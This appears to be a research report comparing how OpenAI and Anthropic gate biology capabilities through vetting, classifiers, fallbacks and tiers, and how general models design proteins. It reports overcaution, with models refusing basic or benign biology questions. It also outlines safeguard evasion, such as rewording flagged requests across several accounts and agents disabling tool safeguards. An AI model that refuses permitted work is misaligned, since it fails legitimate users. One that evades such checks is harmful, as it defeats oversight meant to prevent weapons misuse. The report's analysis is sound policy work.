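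The first expansion, on 29 May, was for biodefence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for selected US government bodies and allied partners that work on public health or biodefence. OpenAI also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which is trying to speed up vaccine development. In the same announcement, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for developers of defensive tools, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. Qualified developers from any country can apply.

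The application form, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, offers free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API, which lets a developer's own software call the model. Applicants have to answer questions about biosecurity and access controls and explain how they will make their results available. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. Biosecurity and sharing can conflict, since the findings most useful to defenders may also interest an attacker.

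In June, OpenAI opened the research preview to eligible organisations worldwide. According to an update to OpenAI's April announcement, the preview ended on 11 September and GPT-Rosalind became a regular product, still available only to organisations that pass the review. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives eligible laboratories at US universities sponsored access. A laboratory's lead scientist applies on behalf of the group, and the plan does not include the API.

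By autumn, OpenAI had also divided access into two tiers. The Research tier is for frontier biological work and includes a version of the 5.5 model and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and offers the 5.5 model with tier-specific safeguards and stricter monitoring than in the Research tier. The stricter monitoring makes sense if Discovery users passed a lighter review, because it can make up for some of what OpenAI doesn't know about them. Discovery customers need a further review to move up to Research.

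In the October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI still treats trust-based access as a safeguard. The June card described the model's limits under the title "Model-level boundaries against harmful biological and cyber assistance". The corresponding title in October is "Model behavior and system safeguards", which suggests a larger role for controls around the model. The new title doesn't establish that OpenAI now blocks answers in real time or that it changed what the model refuses. The clearest change since June is the division into tiers, which means the June card no longer describes the safeguards that every GPT-Rosalind user encounters.

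### The case for vetting

Vetting users lets a developer's model answer legitimate questions that it would otherwise refuse. Experts interviewed for *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

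A developer that knows nothing about its users has to treat them all alike. Suppose 100,000 people send a public model the same ambiguous question and ten of them mean harm. If the developer refuses everyone, it stops the ten but also turns away 99,990 people with a good reason to ask. Now suppose vetting admits all the legitimate users and keeps out nine of the ten others. The model can answer everyone who remains, and only about one in 100,000 means harm. These invented numbers could understate the remaining risk, because the person who gets through works at an approved organisation and so may have the training and equipment that the other nine lacked.

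Vetted users are also easier to hold to account. Someone who loses a free account can open another under a new name, but an employer can identify a scientist who misuses GPT-Rosalind, and the whole organisation may lose access. The employer therefore has a reason to monitor use itself, and OpenAI has someone to contact about a puzzling query. This accountability may also deter misuse that no classifier would detect.

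OpenAI also wants advanced AI to give an advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and a model that refuses their questions can't do that. This argument for access is persuasive for a public health agency planning its response to an outbreak. It applies less directly to most commercial drug discovery, where the case for access depends on the value of the medicines.

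### Insiders, stolen accounts and customers' security

A review of an organisation can establish that it is a real company with a real research programme, but not that every employee means well or will still mean well in two years. OpenAI therefore requires insider-risk controls, limits access to people who need it and monitors for use that doesn't fit the approved purpose. Monitoring should expose a detergent chemist who starts asking about viruses, but it is less likely to expose a virologist whose harmful questions closely resemble their normal work. A virologist also has more of the skills that misuse would require.

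An outsider may also gain access. Teran describes the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to vetted cybersecurity partners in April 2026. Reports of unauthorised access appeared within days of the announcement. The case shows how soon a restricted model can attract intruders, but it is weak evidence of how secure GPT-Rosalind is, because it involved a different company and a model restricted for its hacking skills.

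OpenAI requires strong identity controls and says it monitors for unauthorised access. But someone who steals a scientist's account can use the same model, which will discuss sophisticated biology, until someone notices the theft. There is no real-time blocking, so the only immediate obstacle is the model's refusal of malicious requests. A careful thief can try to avoid a refusal by posing as the scientist.

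Both problems grow with the number of customers. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in, independently of the others. With 20 customers, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 200 customers, it is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Expanding eligibility therefore makes the arrangement depend on the security of more organisations, and a university laboratory rarely has the security staff of a drug company.

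OpenAI responds by making security a condition of access and watching for customers that let their controls lapse. The contract lets it require fixes or withdraw the model. But the June card describes no regular audits of customers and gives no figures on rejected applicants or revoked access. Without such figures, outsiders can't judge how strictly OpenAI applies its rules.

### Who gets left out

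Vetting can also keep out people who would use the model well. Teran warns that products like GPT-Rosalind concentrate access to advanced biological AI in enterprise programmes. OpenAI asks for strong governance and enterprise-grade security, and both cost money. A small group with good intentions and a promising idea for a neglected disease may have neither.

OpenAI has acknowledged the general concern. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), which is about a programme of free access to its general models, it wrote that the benefits of frontier AI should not go mainly to "a few companies and well-resourced labs". Applicants in the programme's first wave requested up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI decided to fill an initial 10,000 by lottery.

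Sponsored places in GPT-Rosalind's Biodefense and Academic programmes remove much of the cost for those who qualify. Scientists without access to the model can still use OpenAI's biology plugin and its Rosalind Workbench, a set of research tools and guided workflows. But a malaria laboratory at a Kenyan university can't join the Academic Plan. It would have to apply under an Enterprise or Business agreement, or propose a project that fits the Biodefense programme. OpenAI could extend the plan to other countries, but it would then have to verify many small laboratories under unfamiliar rules.

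### Accidents by people who mean well

Vetting largely tests users' intentions, but well-intentioned users can still cause accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI now lets more people do advanced work, and do it faster, so the total number of accidents could rise even if each experiment is as safe as before. GovAI accepts that accidents usually do less damage than deliberate attacks, and presents biosafety as a foundation for measures against misuse, not a replacement for them.

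A start-up that has worked only with yeast could pass OpenAI's review, then use the model to start work on a microbe that can infect people before it has the training or ventilation to handle one safely. Monitoring for malice would not detect this risk, because the start-up means no harm and did not lie on its application. A model that refuses less may also prevent some accidents, since a scientist who asks how to contain a sample safely needs a full answer. The net effect on accidents is unknown.

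OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* counts accidental releases among biological threats, and the company considers an applicant's biosafety controls before granting special access to its general models. For GPT-Rosalind, it asks about safety oversight and research governance, which could include biosafety, but the June card doesn't list specific biosafety requirements. GovAI would explicitly require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before anyone gets managed access to a model with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities.

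A developer could base such a requirement on oversight that laboratories already have. In August 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed in its *Request for Comment* to extend its biosafety rules from work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, and to strengthen the committees that oversee biosafety at each institution. OpenAI could then ask an applicant for evidence of a committee's approval instead of judging the laboratory itself. But the NIH is a funder, so a private company that takes none of its money may have no such committee.

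A certificate would also miss many of the people GovAI worries about most. These "gray zone" actors include hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers who work with dangerous materials at the edges of the normal rules, without clearly harmful aims. Few of them would pass OpenAI's review, and they can use a general or open-weight model instead. Some of GovAI's other proposals could reach them without involving an AI company. It wants insurers, grant-makers and investors to check biosafety standards before they commit money, and it calls for a central registry of accidents and near misses in work that uses AI. For laboratories that run experiments automatically, it proposes physical containment standards and rules for when the equipment must stop until someone has reviewed the work.

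## Claude Fable and Mythos: one general model with two sets of biology safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same general model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards restrict work in biology and cybersecurity. Only users Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields. OpenAI instead trained a separate model for biologists and then decided who could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the pair in June. Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 on 9 November.

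The shared model is strong in biology, though it is not a specialist edition. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 used open-source software to design proteins to bind to 12 targets. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half of them bound, compared with a typical 10–15% in protein design. On three targets, the best designs bound ten times as strongly as the best entries in public competitions. For one of those three, however, Anthropic counted only entries aimed at the same part of the target, and an entry aimed at a different part did about as well.

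### What happens to a flagged question

Suppose a plant scientist asks Fable 5.1 to help analyse how a tomato virus mutates. A classifier running alongside Fable checks whether the request falls in a restricted field of biology and whether Fable is producing a harmful answer. If it finds neither, Fable answers as usual. Virology is a restricted field, so the classifier would probably flag this request. The system would then send it to Claude Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, to answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

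Users can see when Fable switches to a fallback model, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews the leading developers' system cards, noted in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The fallback model was then the older Opus 4.8. If the switch were hidden, a scientist might mistake a weaker model's answer for the best that Fable could do.

A fallback hinders the user less than a refusal does. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that the model is comparable to Fable 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some. A student with a textbook question would probably notice no difference. The difference would matter more to someone designing a protein, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 the weaker model in biology. Long tasks can also suffer. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through after a harmless request set off the safeguards.

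The fallback model also has safeguards, so a question that Fable passes to it might still go unanswered. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) shows how this could happen. The researcher who writes the site and a colleague asked several models to explain a technique for removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find the microbes in them. The colleague, an expert on the subject, gave Opus 5's report 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two Chinese open-weight models scored 85%, one of them for five cents. The test shows that a newer Claude model can be less useful to a biologist than the one before it, though one question graded by one person is not enough to rank the models.

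According to the notice shown with the refusal, Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards because it is more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* supports the claim about capability. It reports that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a test of protein design with its safeguards off, above the 79.1% of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricts partly for its skill in biology. A fallback model has to be useful without being capable enough to be unsafe. As the Opus models improve, Anthropic has to keep an older one as the fallback or restrict the newer one as well.

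### Why the first classifier blocked almost all biology

Fable 5 originally sent nearly every biology question to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that The Verge tested Fable at launch and found that it would not describe a cell membrane or explain what mitochondria do, what causes hay fever, or how asthma drugs work. Fable sometimes answered "What is DNA?", and Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly all the questions Fable sent to it.

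Anthropic did this deliberately, because it had concluded that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon and did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The drug's developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a request for help with the same research today might look like an interest in poisons.

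Anthropic chose to release Fable with a crude classifier so that programmers, lawyers and everyone else outside biology could start using the model. It estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic reported that all of Fable's safeguards together fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor measure of how often biologists are interrupted, since most people never ask about biology. If biologists accounted for one session in fifty and the classifier interrupted all of them, the average would rise by only two percentage points.

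This was clearly the better choice for users outside biology. Biologists lost little compared with what they had before, because they could still use the earlier Opus models. But they had to put up with interruptions when they asked trivial questions, and Anthropic knew in advance that this would frustrate them.

### The August rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. The company began with what it calls the classifier's constitution, the written rules that distinguish restricted from allowed content. Over several weeks, it rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier on that data, and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

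Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very probably harmless, and clearly harmless. The classifier blocks the first two groups and part of the third. The third group serves as a safety margin, because a classifier set to block only the first two would let some dual-use requests through. The margin was very large at launch. The rewritten classifier has a smaller one but still blocks some harmless questions.

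In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People can now usually get Fable's help with a blood test result, a symptom or their biology homework, and doctors and nurses can use it for more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

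In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim. If the narrower claim is accurate, working biologists would have seen a smaller improvement.

Neither version shows how many dangerous requests now get through. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks a day, five of them caused by people who meant harm. An 85% cut would leave 150, or 145 if the new classifier missed all five harmful requests, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. The number of fallbacks measures convenience for ordinary users. Anthropic has to test the classifier on a set of harmful requests to measure safety, but it gives no figure for that in its announcement and says only that the classifier still "generally" fires.

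### Access for life scientists

Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program for professional biologists in partnership with the US government. Vetted users get Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. They do not get looser rules on hacking, for which Anthropic has a separate Cyber Verification Program. The life sciences programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, which should help with questions like the one Opus 5.5 refused.

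The programme started slowly. In June, the first users of Mythos 5 were mostly people who defend computer systems. On 27 August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but those in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models for their research. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first few participants in the verification programme. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. OpenAI had opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in June.

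Working so closely with a government can leave users without access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A laboratory that builds its research around a restricted model risks losing access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Anthropic's life sciences programme as recently expanded and open to applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical research. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It is also introducing a system in which customers store the data on their own infrastructure, where automated monitoring still runs, and their own staff normally carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets, which matter a great deal in drug discovery, but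 the people reviewing a suspicious exchange may be colleagues of the person who wrote it.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-1 closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold, and CB-2 resembles the part of Critical that concerns new threats.

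Anthropic has treated every version of Mythos since June as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has not been entirely confident that they fall short of CB-2. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it called the CB-2 decision a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic made the same decision "with some uncertainty" in the system card for Mythos 5.1. The three decisions may not use exactly the same definition, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records an August change to the threshold for new weapons.

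For version 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of participants 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help, in one scenario on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth metals. These subjects are presumably safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. The results appear in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which quotes the system card:

- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the reports produced with Opus 5.5.
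- Of the 32 participants, 27 stated that they could not have finished in 16 hours without it.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, so the teams worked at about seven and a half times the estimated normal speed. However, the graders thought the teams' plans were unlikely to work. That fits Anthropic's conclusion that the model is very good at reading the literature and analysing data but can't yet supply an expert's judgement. The estimates of time saved are opinions, and a comparison with teams working without the model would be stronger evidence.

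Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. But he asks what result would have changed the decision, and he doubts that exercises like this one will detect a step change in advance. In his scenario, each model does a little better than the last, and each time the developer decides that the improvement is not enough. Then someone finds a way around the models' typical failures, and the danger rises without a new model to test.

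The exercise gives some support to this worry. Teams reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the products and tools around the model. If so, better software could raise the scores without any change to the model. A skilled user could also make up for the model's poor judgement by discarding its bad ideas. And a developer can't easily repeat an exercise with dozens of experts every time the software improves. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic relies heavily on tests that need many people. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

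Anthropic doesn't wait for a model to reach CB-2 before it acts, so a late warning would do less harm than it otherwise might. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic added protections against new weapons in June despite concluding that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. The essay proposes making this practice explicit by adding warning levels between the thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has reduced. That would partly meet Mowshowitz's request, because a developer would have to state in advance which results call for more protection.

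### What each design requires to be tested again

A developer that trains a separate biology model has to repeat the tests of its skill, refusals and conduct outside biology. Anthropic largely avoids this because Fable and Mythos share their parameters, so a test of whether the model follows instructions or cheats at its tasks applies to both. The August rewrite didn't change those parameters, so Anthropic had no reason to check whether it had made Fable worse at writing code.

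Anthropic had to retest the classifier for harmless requests it flags, harmful requests it misses and tricks that get past it. Mythos's looser safeguards need separate tests. A new fallback model changes what flagged users receive, so Anthropic has to know how much biology that model can do. A more capable Fable may also require new rules, even if the old classifier works as well as before, because a request that was safe for one model to answer may not be safe for a more capable one.

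Because Fable and Mythos share a model, it is also easier to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The gap is well within the standard error of about four points that Anthropic reported for the same benchmark in September. The loss on biology tasks alone could be much larger than the average. OpenAI's scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 don't isolate the effect of refusals in this way.

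A drawback of sharing one model is that any refusal Anthropic trains into it affects both scientists and the public. Training it to decline advanced virology questions would also deny answers to vetted virologists, while training it to answer them would make Fable rely more on its classifier to block those answers. OpenAI, by contrast, could relax GPT-Rosalind's refusals without changing its public models.

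### When the classifier fails

If Fable's classifier misses a dangerous request, an anonymous member of the public can use the full biological ability of Mythos. The model's own refusals are then the only immediate obstacle. Anthropic's June warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards describes roughly the capability that person would have.

Repeated attempts make a bypass more likely. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of attempts and an attacker rewords the same request 50 times. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would get through at least once 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and 50 flagged requests from one account should attract attention, but the attacker can spread them over several accounts. In September, Anthropic reported that its own and outside testing had found no critical way around Fable's cyber safeguards. The announcement included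 no comparable result for biology.

OpenAI's separate model looks safer here, because tricking a public OpenAI model does not give anyone GPT-Rosalind. The amount of protection depends on how far the tuned model is ahead of the public one, and in June GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was not far ahead of GPT-5.5. If a company's general model is nearly as good at biology as its specialist one, the general model's safeguards matter about as much as they do for Fable.

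For vetted users the comparison is reversed, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, while Mythos still has some safeguards, though looser ones. If these include a classifier with narrower rules, as Anthropic's description suggests, a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account would face one more barrier on Mythos than on GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

If Fable's classifier has a weakness, the same trick can work for every public user. Anthropic can fix the weakness for all of them at once without retraining Fable, though the August rewrite took several weeks.

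## GPT-6: protein design by a general model

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. These are general models, so the result tests the assumption that specialist skill in biology requires specialist models. The title of the GPT-6 preprint ends with "Beyond Specialized Models". OpenAI had earlier built a specialist model, GPT-4b micro, which it trained on protein data for its work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences.

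### What OpenAI gave the models

The most demanding task was to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. A designer has to find a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, then a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. Most designs fail, so the designer also has to choose which candidates to make and test. Biologists have dedicated software for each step.

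OpenAI tested four models on 14 computational tasks, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report. The models were GPT-6, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2, the older GPT-5.6 for comparison, and a research model that OpenAI uses only internally. They took instructions in ordinary language and could write and run code, but did not use any specialist biology model to generate designs.

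*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the model handled a request for a protein that binds IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that contact. Users could also specify the number of helices or ask for a particular amino acid to be buried, and OpenAI says the models followed such instructions almost perfectly.

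### Two rounds in the laboratory

Onava, a protein company, made and tested GPT-6.2's designs in two rounds. The second round included two kinds of antibody redesign. Nanobodies are small, simple antibodies.

| Task | GPT-6.2's part | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small binders to five targets | The three-dimensional shape | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies | The amino acid sequence | 182 | 128 (70%) |
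| New versions of fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | The amino acid sequence | 272 | 179 (66%) |

GPT-6.2 produced the shapes for the new binders, but specialist models supplied the sequences and selected the candidates for testing. As 凤凰网 points out, the claim to need no specialist model therefore holds only for the first half of the process. One way to measure GPT-6.2's contribution would be to run shapes from another program through the same sequence model and selection, and compare the hit rates.

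In the antibody work, GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself, but it started from proteins that already bound their targets. A sequence with only a few changes will often keep working, so the 70% and 10.9% figures measure very different achievements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2's sequences differed from the original binders by a median of 50% for the target VEGF-A, 43% for MDM2, and only 15% for PD-1.

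Every target in the first round yielded at least one binder, but 18 of the 35 binders were for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation. VEGF-A had eight, PD-L1 five, IL-7Rα three and TrkA one. If Onava tested equal numbers of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from less than 2% for TrkA to about 28% for IL-17A. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which targets OpenAI picked.

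### GPT-6.2 against dedicated tools

RFdiffusion, a widely used program for designing protein shapes, had a success rate of 19% across five targets in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2's rate is lower, but adds that hit rates depend on how strictly researchers screen designs before testing and what they count as binding. For the same reason, a rate above 19% would not have proved that GPT-6.2 was better at designing proteins.

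A well-funded laboratory could tolerate this gap in success rates. If each GPT-6.2 design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, the laboratory needs 20 designs for a 90% chance of at least one success. At 19%, it needs 11. Using GPT-6.2 would therefore roughly double the number of proteins to make. But for a target as hard as TrkA, 20 designs would produce at least one success only about a quarter of the time.

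But the 2023 version of RFdiffusion is old. Teran notes that a third version, about ten times as fast as its predecessor, came out in December 2025. Even newer tools exist, such as *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA. NVIDIA reports that another of its tools, Proteina-Complexa, produced binders to 115 of 127 targets, with hit rates from 40% to 63.5% in some of its tests. NVIDIA chose these results to highlight its own tool, and its targets differed from OpenAI's. Even so, dedicated tools are probably still well ahead at making binders that work in the laboratory.

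The general models did better on computational tests. MotifBench measures whether a model can design a protein around a given piece of structure. OpenAI's internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, compared with 50% for the dedicated program DiffDock-L. It also improved on GPT-5.6 at ranking mutations by their effect on stability, scoring 0.57, up from 0.41.

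OpenAI cautions that memorised answers may have affected some of these benchmarks. In its post on GPT-4b micro, OpenAI had also called computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not make a model more useful in the real world. GPT-6.2 is still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, and researchers have yet to test whether the new proteins bind only to their targets, stay stable, have the intended effect and are safe.

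### How general is a general model?

A developer can call a model general and still have trained it on a lot of biology. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested how well several companies' models could predict the next amino acid when given the start of a little-studied bacterial protein. The latest Claude models could predict it, but not after Tu shuffled the sequences. They could also predict it for 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close relatives among earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model in the comparison.

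Tu infers from this that Anthropic trained the models on large numbers of protein sequences. The evidence is indirect but strong. The ability extends to protein families that no paper has discussed, so the models can't have learned it from the scientific literature. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of this ability. OpenAI's model seems to have become useful for protein design without the kind of training that Claude received, so it is better evidence that specialist skill can come from general training.

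Some researchers doubt that this skill reflects a deep understanding of proteins. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's structure as a human expert would, and checked its reasoning for signs of memorisation. Ouyang concluded that the model relied on recall rather than reasoning. The study covered structure prediction with Claude, so it doesn't settle how GPT-6.2 designs binders. Whether a model recalls or reasons affects the risk it poses. A model that mostly recalls could still help a novice make a known weapon, which is the concern behind OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1. Help with a new kind of weapon would more often depend on reasoning about proteins that nobody has described.

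### Agents that operate design tools

A general model can design proteins by running specialized software. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August, describes how Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 ran open-source design tools against 15 targets. They found binders for 14, and between 22% and 35% of the designs bound. That is two to three times GPT-6.2's rate, though the targets and the screening differed. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested the designs.

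Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude had not suddenly learned protein physics. The specialist models designed the proteins, and Claude chose, ran and combined those models. Claude also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, full of expert advice on running such a campaign. The result therefore doesn't show what Claude would have achieved for someone who knew nothing about protein design. However, Anthropic published the prompt, so the next user doesn't need the expertise to write one.

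Adaptyv Bio rated Claude "at least expert-level" at coordinating the tools and recalled that installing a structure-prediction program could once take hours. Adaptyv is not a disinterested judge, because it sponsors a design competition with Anthropic. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provides independent evidence for a different general model. SecureBio tested that model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off and found that it excelled at running protein design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools.

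The vast majority of protein designers still could not afford to repeat Anthropic's campaign in August, because Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. A month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that an internal general model had made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast, in just under four weeks. If the whole campaign sped up that much, the same computation would cost up to $2,500 per target. Anthropic is releasing the faster code, which will also help people who never use Claude, whatever their purpose.

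### The risks of the combination

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) divides the risks of combining agents with biological tools into two groups. Agents may lower the barriers to entry by choosing a tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its results for someone who couldn't do so alone, which requires no scientific advance. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping an expert group design or optimise something that would otherwise have been impractical.

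The Forum also doubts that restrictions on individual tools will hold. An agent might reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers and open software, or help restore abilities that the tool's makers had filtered out. SecureBio's result makes such reproduction more credible, although a published tool is easier to reproduce than a secret one. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a tool are unlikely to be enough by themselves, since an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. Epoch AI found that few design tools have documented safeguards.

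Monitoring also has to change, because a classifier that reads a chatbot's questions and answers can miss a project whose warning signs are spread over many tool calls, pieces of code and data requests. The Forum recommends that developers monitor this activity directly. For the riskiest workflows, developers could add access restrictions, further authorisation, logs and human review.

The brief is explicitly preliminary and doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are. Laboratory work also remains an obstacle, because an agent may produce a thousand designs overnight, but someone still has to make and test them. Teran describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories. But experts told Teran that such laboratories mostly automate particular workflows and can't switch between tasks as a person can.

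### What the label "biology model" misses

A policy that covered only models labelled for biology would have odd results. It could well apply to the small models that Doll and colleagues trained on German medical text, but it would leave out GPT-6.2, which designs protein shapes, and Claude Fable 5.2, which predicts protein sequences better than the open models built for that purpose. It might cover the design tools in Anthropic's campaign but not Claude, even though Claude is what would make them usable by a non-specialist.

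The Forum wants developers to test agents and biological tools together, because testing a model alone can badly understate what a user could do with the tools they can get. Running the same tasks with and without the tools would also show how much of the skill comes from the model itself, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to restrict the model, its access to a tool, or both.

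Such results, like those of Anthropic's 16-hour exercise, can go out of date without any change to the model, in this case because a design tool has become better or faster. To some extent, the large developers already look beyond models labelled as biology editions. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High and Anthropic applies its weapons thresholds to Mythos, though neither model is a biology edition.

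### What tuning still adds

Tuning for biology still makes a measurable difference. For example, in OpenAI's tests of help with real laboratory protocols, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored about seven points higher than the general model it was based on. That skill is useful in the lab, where being good at designing proteins on a computer is little help with a failed experiment. Small gains in reliability also add up over a long project.

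How often a model refuses may matter more than either. Because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses fewer requests, a user can get more from it even where it has no more knowledge than GPT-5.5. Testing protein design on a general model with its safeguards off would not show this difference.

These are good reasons to look closely at a tuned model. The label is also easy to use, because a regulator can read it before any testing. The regulator could reasonably use it to put a model on the list for testing, provided that the list also includes general models with similar skills.

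## Measuring safeguards: SecureBio's tests and the refusal benchmarks

A developer can switch a model's safeguards on and off, so an outside tester can run the same model with and without them to see what each layer does. SecureBio did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release on 17 November 2026, and found a weakness that tests of the public product would have missed. The results of such tests depend on how the tester counts refusals. Several groups published biology refusal benchmarks in 2026, and these groups disagree about what a good model should refuse.

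### One model under several safeguard settings

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the same model. In one, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen for dangerous biology, which left only the refusals trained into the model. A "railfree" version lacked those refusals too. The others had the full safeguards of the public product.

SecureBio measured the model's knowledge with several question sets, including its Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions on practical virology focus on troubleshooting experiments. They cover methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material. With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for PhD-level experts. It did about as well on a newer edition that makes shortcuts harder, so clever guessing is unlikely to explain the result.

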